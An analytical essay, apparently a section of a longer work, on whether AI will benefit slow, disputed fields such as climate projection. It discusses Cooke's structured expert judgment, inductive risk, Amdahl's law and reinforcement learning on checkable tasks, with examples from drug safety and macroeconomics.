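People can test an expert on other questions even if they cannot check the answer they want. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method for this and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts give three numbers for each unknown quantity: a low value with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value with an even chance, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance of being too low. They do the same for "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the study's organisers know or will soon learn.

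For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the four bands around these values 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The method measures the departure from this pattern by

*D* = 2*n* Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of seed questions, *p*ⱼ is the expected share of answers in band *j*, and *s*ⱼ is the actual share. The expert's accuracy score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. The table shows scores for 20 seed questions, assuming that as many answers fall above the middle value as below it, and as many above the range as below it.

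| Answers outside the expert's range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20, as expected | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight in the combined estimate, regardless of fame or seniority. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

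Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used this approach in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), the survey that Lorenz and Fritz later repeated with language models. They asked 22 experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 5°C of warming, the combined middle estimate was 51 centimetres by 2100, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 178 centimetres. For 2°C, the figures were 26 and 81 centimetres.

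Cooke's method can identify overconfident experts decades before anyone knows the sea level of 2100. But it assumes that experts who are accurate on the seed questions will also be accurate on the real one, and Kahneman and Klein's work on partial expertise gives reason to doubt this. An expert may know the recent measurements well and still be wrong about how an ice sheet will collapse in a much warmer world.

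Researchers could weight AI systems in the same way, with two changes. A model's training data may contain the answers to the seed questions, so the questions should concern measurements that nobody has published yet. Every judge should also answer the same number of questions, because a longer test is stricter: it reveals smaller departures from perfect calibration. With 2,000 questions, a system with 12 per cent of answers outside its ranges would score only about 0.04, although it is better calibrated than the human expert who scored 0.62 with 4 of 20 answers (20 per cent) outside.

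The method would also need to account for shared errors. If five copies of one model each received full weight, they could outvote a human expert while contributing little more evidence than one copy. One advantage of AI systems as subjects is that they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Researchers could use them to test the assumption behind the method by checking whether good scores on one-year questions about ice predict good scores on five-year questions, though they would still have to wait five years for the results.

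### What people contribute besides accuracy

People contribute theories as well as estimates. If a scientist explains why an ice sheet might collapse, others can test parts of that explanation before 2100, which they cannot do with only a number for that year. AI systems can also propose explanations, so this human advantage may not last, but it is a reason to judge a system by its explanations as well as its numerical score.

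People also decide which mistakes to risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug is free of a deadly poison should need stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

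The estimates from the ice-sheet survey show how much this can matter. Suppose a city is deciding how much sea-level rise from melting ice to plan for, and each centimetre of error has a fixed cost. If planning for too little costs *u* per centimetre and planning for too much costs *v*, the cheapest choice on average is the level that the rise has a probability of

*u* / (*u* + *v*)

of staying below. If the two costs are equal, a city preparing for 5°C of warming should plan for the middle estimate of 51 centimetres. If planning for too little costs 19 times as much, the probability is 95 per cent, so the city should plan for 178 centimetres.

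The usual reply, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made in 1956, is that scientists should report only probabilities and leave the decision to others. That works fairly well here, because the city can choose its own costs. But Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that similar choices come up earlier, when scientists select methods and interpret evidence. For example, in studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide whether borderline tissue samples showed tumours. Counting them raised the risk of a false alarm but lowered the risk of missing a real danger.

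An AI system also has to handle borderline cases, and its developers influence how it does so, perhaps unintentionally, through the examples and rewards they choose. The city still has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is and take responsibility for the result, but keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement, though they also cite evidence that supervisors become passive and less alert when an algorithm does the work.

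### Whether reliance on AI narrows science

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. If many researchers rely on the same few tools, they may favour questions and methods that suit those tools and neglect others. They may also believe they are exploring every reasonable possibility when they are exploring only those the tools can handle. Researchers would be slow to discover what they had missed in a field where nobody can quickly check the answers.

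Some evidence from AI agents supports this worry. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents left out the method that most human teams had used. Using models from several companies may not remove shared errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that supposedly independent trading recommendations from language models tended to err in the same direction, by expecting prices to rise.

The best reply is that AI also makes it much cheaper to analyse the same data in different ways. Few research groups could afford to have 70 teams analyse their data, but Gao and Xiao built a system of agents that lists reasonable ways to analyse a published study and runs a selection of them. They tested it on ten studies, typically for $56 each. In two of the studies, none of the alternative analyses that the system classed as valid gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. Most of the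 choices that could overturn a conclusion did not appear in the published text. A climate research group could use the same approach to find out how much a rainfall estimate depends on the statistical method.

Such a system can still include only the methods its agents think of. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the categories the researchers had prepared. Human science is not always diverse either; climate models, for example, share code. Whether AI narrows a field will depend largely on how people use it. A group will lose variety if it asks one model for one answer, but it could end up with more variety than it has now if people and several different models first work separately and compare their methods only afterwards.

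## Whether slow and disputed fields will benefit less

The argument that fields like climate projection will gain less from AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The recent gains in AI come largely from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
2. Those gains transfer only partly to other work.
3. The substitutes for a checker, such as grader models with rubrics, train a model less well.
4. Some fields depend on work that has no checker.
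5. Those fields will therefore gain less from AI.

The first three premises describe AI as it is in 2026. The fourth will always be partly true, since nobody can measure the rainfall of 2060 before 2060. The conclusion is a prediction, so it also needs the unstated premise that AI will keep depending on checkers as much as it does now.

The history of individual companies gives the first premise some support. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short blog posts begun in 2024, examines each company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025.

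In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Patel suspects instead that Anthropic sped up because large-scale reinforcement learning reached it a year later than OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

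Reinforcement learning cannot explain all the recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published a falling curve of prediction penalties for the company's models, like the one OpenAI published in November. He notes that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The first premise is therefore better supported for mathematics and programming than for AI as a whole.

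The second and third premises fit the evidence so far. Karpathy writes that a model can improve at work that cannot be checked automatically only if its other skills happen to generalise, or through weaker means such as imitation. Models have become better at judging arguments and research plans but are still worse at it than people. Training with rubrics made one model's medical answers more complete but less accurate.

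The fourth premise is true of some work, but people may apply it to too much. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research task to 12 models released over three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from a right answer that a checker had nothing to score, so the task would have looked uncheckable at the time. The later models' attempts were good enough to score.

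Even if all four premises are true, slow and disputed fields may still benefit substantially, though less than others. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. A field that reaches the same point two years later would eventually gain as much, despite having gained less in the meantime.

### A research programme as a training task

Stephan Hoyer, whose atmospheric model Claude extended in a couple of hours, made a good case for the argument at the same meeting in September. According to Columbia Climate School, he said that the most valuable training tasks have "extremely verifiable answers", such as code that has to pass tests, and that agents have improved much less where the measure of success is fuzzy. He finds it hard to imagine fitting "a coherent research agenda over multiple years" into the training loop.

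Some arithmetic supports his view. If a research agenda takes three years, 100 training steps run one after another would take 300 years. With eight attempts per step, training would also need 800 complete agendas, each producing a single score for thousands of decisions.

But three years is how long people take to finish one agenda. If agents could finish it in a week, the 100 steps would take about two years. Agents could work that fast in fields where researchers need only computers, such as machine learning, but not where the research includes ten winters of snow measurements.

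Someone would also have to decide how to score an agenda when it ended. Tao points out in an interview with Patel, *Terence Tao*, that Copernicus's theory, in which the planets circle the sun, was at first less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred theory, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. The newer theory predicted better only after Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses. A system that scored theories in 1550 by their accuracy would have rewarded work on the wrong one. Tao adds that an idea's fruitfulness depends partly on what later scientists do with it, so he doubts that AI can learn to assess ideas through reinforcement learning the way it learns narrower tasks.

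### How much the uncheckable part slows a project

A field can benefit from AI even if AI helps with only part of its work, but the remaining part limits the benefit. If checkable work takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and AI makes that work *s* times as fast, the whole project runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

Suppose a hydrologist estimating a city's heaviest storms spends six months writing code and processing records, and four months deciding which records to trust and which statistical method suits them. If AI makes the coding and processing ten times as fast, that work takes 0.6 months. The whole project then takes 4.6 months instead of ten, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

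| Checkable share of the time | Checkable part 10 times as fast | Checkable part instantaneous | Checkable part 10 times as fast, the rest twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 7.1 |

The hydrologist's project can never run more than 2.5 times as fast while her decisions still take four months, however fast the code becomes. Making those decisions twice as fast would help her more than making all the checkable work instantaneous. A field with much uncheckable work can therefore benefit a great deal even if only a little of AI's skill at checkable work transfers to it.

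The formula assumes that the uncheckable part stays the same size, but it may grow or shrink. Tao says that with AI, ideas now take almost no effort to generate, and that scientists have to sort through them. If sorting through extra results increased the hydrologist's four months to eight, her project would run only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

However, plentiful computing power can make some decisions unnecessary. The hydrologist could run all ten statistical methods instead of choosing one. If they all lead to the same pipe size, the city does not need to know which method is best.

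The formula compares how long the same project takes before and after AI, so it also leaves out projects that nobody previously had the resources to attempt. Hoyer doubted that three months of a doctoral student's time would have been enough to add the feature that Claude added, so his team might never have tried.

### Dividing a field into checkable parts

One reply is that very few fields consist entirely of uncheckable work, and that people can keep enlarging the part that a program can score. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry that already does this and puts its size at about $10 billion. Its example is a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company mostly with borrowed money. A firm hires an expert in such deals to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies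 buy thousands of these workplaces and train their models in them. A firm could build one for drainage engineering too.

Patel used to think that this approach had little future. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* recounts a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objected that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains a hundred such tasks, which change from day to day. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training process for each task. He argued that preparing models for these tasks in advance would be pointless if they could soon learn on the job as people do, and insufficient if they couldn't.

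Tom Reed (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Goodhart Singularity*, where he describes engineers at one supplier each spending about a week building a training task to correct a single failure in a leading model. The problem is the amount of labour, though, and AI agents are starting to do some of it.

A more lasting problem is that every part can pass its test while the whole fails, as happened with the translated ocean model and the climate models that warmed too fast. The engineers therefore also need a test of the whole, and no such test exists for a projection for 2060. Where experts dispute the method, their criteria for each part would have the same weakness as any other rubric.

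Dividing the work is still worthwhile. If it raised the checkable share of the hydrologist's project from 60 to 90 per cent, her maximum gain would rise from 2.5 times to ten times. The remaining 10 per cent would consist mostly of the choices that experts dispute.

### Simulations in place of the world

The real climate changes slowly and cannot be rerun, but scientists already have dozens of climate models that can be run quickly and repeatedly. A developer could use them to train an AI system to weigh evidence. The system would see 40 years of artificial weather records from one model and predict the next 40, and a program would score the prediction against the model's output. It could repeat this exercise thousands of times. Because the models differ in how strongly they respond to carbon dioxide, the system would have to infer the response from a short and noisy record, as scientists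 do with the real one.

This would teach the system a useful skill, but also any mistake that all the models share. Gentine, in *Future(s) of Climate Simulations*, names two difficulties for any machine-learning method here. The future climate lies outside the range of the training data, and data do not exist for many processes, such as changes in the carbon stored on land over time. Some emulators trained on the historical record have shown the first difficulty by predicting cooler land when researchers warmed the ocean.

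Reed doubts that simulations can replace experience in most fields, for two reasons. An AI system shut inside a data centre could not tell whether it was getting better at a task it did not yet understand. Much of the necessary information also comes from people's choices, which do not exist until people make them. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players make it useless within five minutes.

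Reed's second reason hardly applies to the atmosphere, which has no preferences and does not react to forecasts. It applies more to emissions, which depend on what billions of people and their governments decide. His first reason does apply to climate models, because a high score in a simulator only shows that a system can predict that simulator.

### Learning methods that need less feedback

Todd's most ambitious reply is that AI may soon learn from much less feedback than it needs now. He expects four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many tasks that are difficult to verify. Better learning algorithms could bring this sooner, perhaps within a year, because searching for them is probably a task whose results can be checked.

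A year ago Patel found a version of this idea "super implausible". He could not see how an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to match the way people keep learning from experience.

He has since changed his mind. In November 2026 he wrote that AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field will probably exist by 2030, and might exist as early as 2027. His main reason is that AI systems became extremely good at well-defined problems in mathematics without learning to ask deep questions or invent new fields. He argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want methods that work and do not need a theory of why they work.

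*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers Cindy Wu's objection that choosing a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel points to the prediction penalty as one measure. He also suggests timing how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Learning methods also tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also works for images.

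Patel still says that AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, so his new view is compatible with the first four premises as descriptions of 2026. But he rejects the assumption that AI will keep depending on checkers for each new skill.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer from Epoch AI's InnovationEval is "No". Forecasts of AI progress also depend heavily on how quickly AI improves at the parts of AI research that are hard to score. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models the ability to judge which small experiments will still work at full scale and the ability to judge whether a better score will mean a more useful system. When both abilities improved equally fast, the model predicted AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. When the second improved only a sixth as fast, the date moved to February 2029. These rates were chosen by the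 author, so the dates are not evidence, but the difference between them shows how much slower progress on work that cannot be checked could matter, even within AI research.

Experts also disagree about the timing. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 per cent.

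Reed argues that even if Todd and Patel are right and AI learns to learn efficiently, this will not help where there is nothing to learn from. For most tasks, he says, the training data contain descriptions of the work but no record of someone doing it, so learning them is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He adds that showing a learning method works requires a varied set of real problems.

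Reed's point is too strong for climate science. People already make useful projections for 2060 without being able to check them against outcomes, so frequent feedback on the final answer cannot be essential. They rely on physics, satellite measurements, laboratory work and traces of ancient climates. An AI system that learned from evidence as efficiently as a good scientist could use all of these and read far more of the literature than any one person.

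However, no learner can extract information that the evidence does not contain. Tao gives the example of Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year and rested on only six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the spacing of the planets, which fitted the same six. Uranus and then the asteroid Ceres also fitted Bode's rule when astronomers found them, but Neptune was far from where the rule put it. Kepler's law was right, and Newton explained it, while Bode's rule was a coincidence. A physical theory or another planet could reveal that coincidence, but a cleverer analysis of the six distances could not.

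Better learning methods should help most where the evidence exists but people have not managed to combine it, as may be the case with some disagreements about clouds. They may help less in predicting a city's heaviest hour of rain in a climate warmer than any in its records, because that may depend partly on things nobody has measured yet.

### Two fields with one obstacle each

Slow feedback and disputed methods are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse in climate projection because it has both. Two other fields help to distinguish them.

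| | Researchers mostly agree on the method | Researchers dispute the method |
|---|---|---|
| **The outcome arrives soon** | Tomorrow's weather | Macroeconomic policy |
| **The outcome arrives late** | Long-term drug safety | A city's rainfall in 2060 |

Medical researchers broadly agree on how to find out whether a drug causes cancer. They randomly assign people to take the drug or a placebo, then count the cancer cases in each group. If no case of a rare cancer appears among 3,000 people who took the drug, a risk as high as about one in 1,000 is still plausible. If none appears among 30,000, the highest plausible risk falls to about one in 10,000. But if the cancer takes 15 years to develop, a five-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

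From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer and found that seven of their mothers had taken the hormone during pregnancy. None of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer had taken it. Eight patients were enough to raise the alarm, but the cancer had taken a generation to appear.

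AI could help by searching health records for early signs of harm, or by predicting from a drug's structure which tissues it might affect. Researchers would still have to wait to learn whether those signs and predictions were reliable. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, also discuss how people may not want to be test subjects while a system's faults are still being discovered, a limit that applies here as well as to self-driving cars.

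In macroeconomics the outcomes come much sooner. Governments publish inflation and unemployment figures every month, and a change in interest rates usually has most of its effect within a few years. Suppose a central bank raises rates and inflation falls from 8 to 3 per cent over the next two years. One economist credits the higher rates, and another thinks inflation would have fallen anyway because a fuel shortage had ended. They agree on all the published figures, but neither can observe the same economy without the rate rise.

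More data would help less than it seems, because central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation. High rates and high inflation therefore often occur together, and a system that learned only this correlation might conclude that raising rates pushes prices up. A simulated economy would need rules for how people respond to higher rates, and those responses are a large part of what the economists dispute. Reed's point about choices that do not yet exist applies fully here. AI agents could quickly show which assumptions lead to which answer, but when many teams analyse the same data and disagree, the most common answer may still be wrong.

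Drug safety and economics therefore need different things from AI. Drug safety researchers would benefit greatly from a reliable early sign of cancer. Economists would learn little from getting monthly figures a week sooner, and would gain more from a natural experiment, such as two similar regions that happened to get different policies. The hydrologist estimating a city's storms needs both earlier evidence and better comparisons. Even if she could see the rainfall of 2060 tomorrow, she would learn little from one wet or dry year about which method was better.
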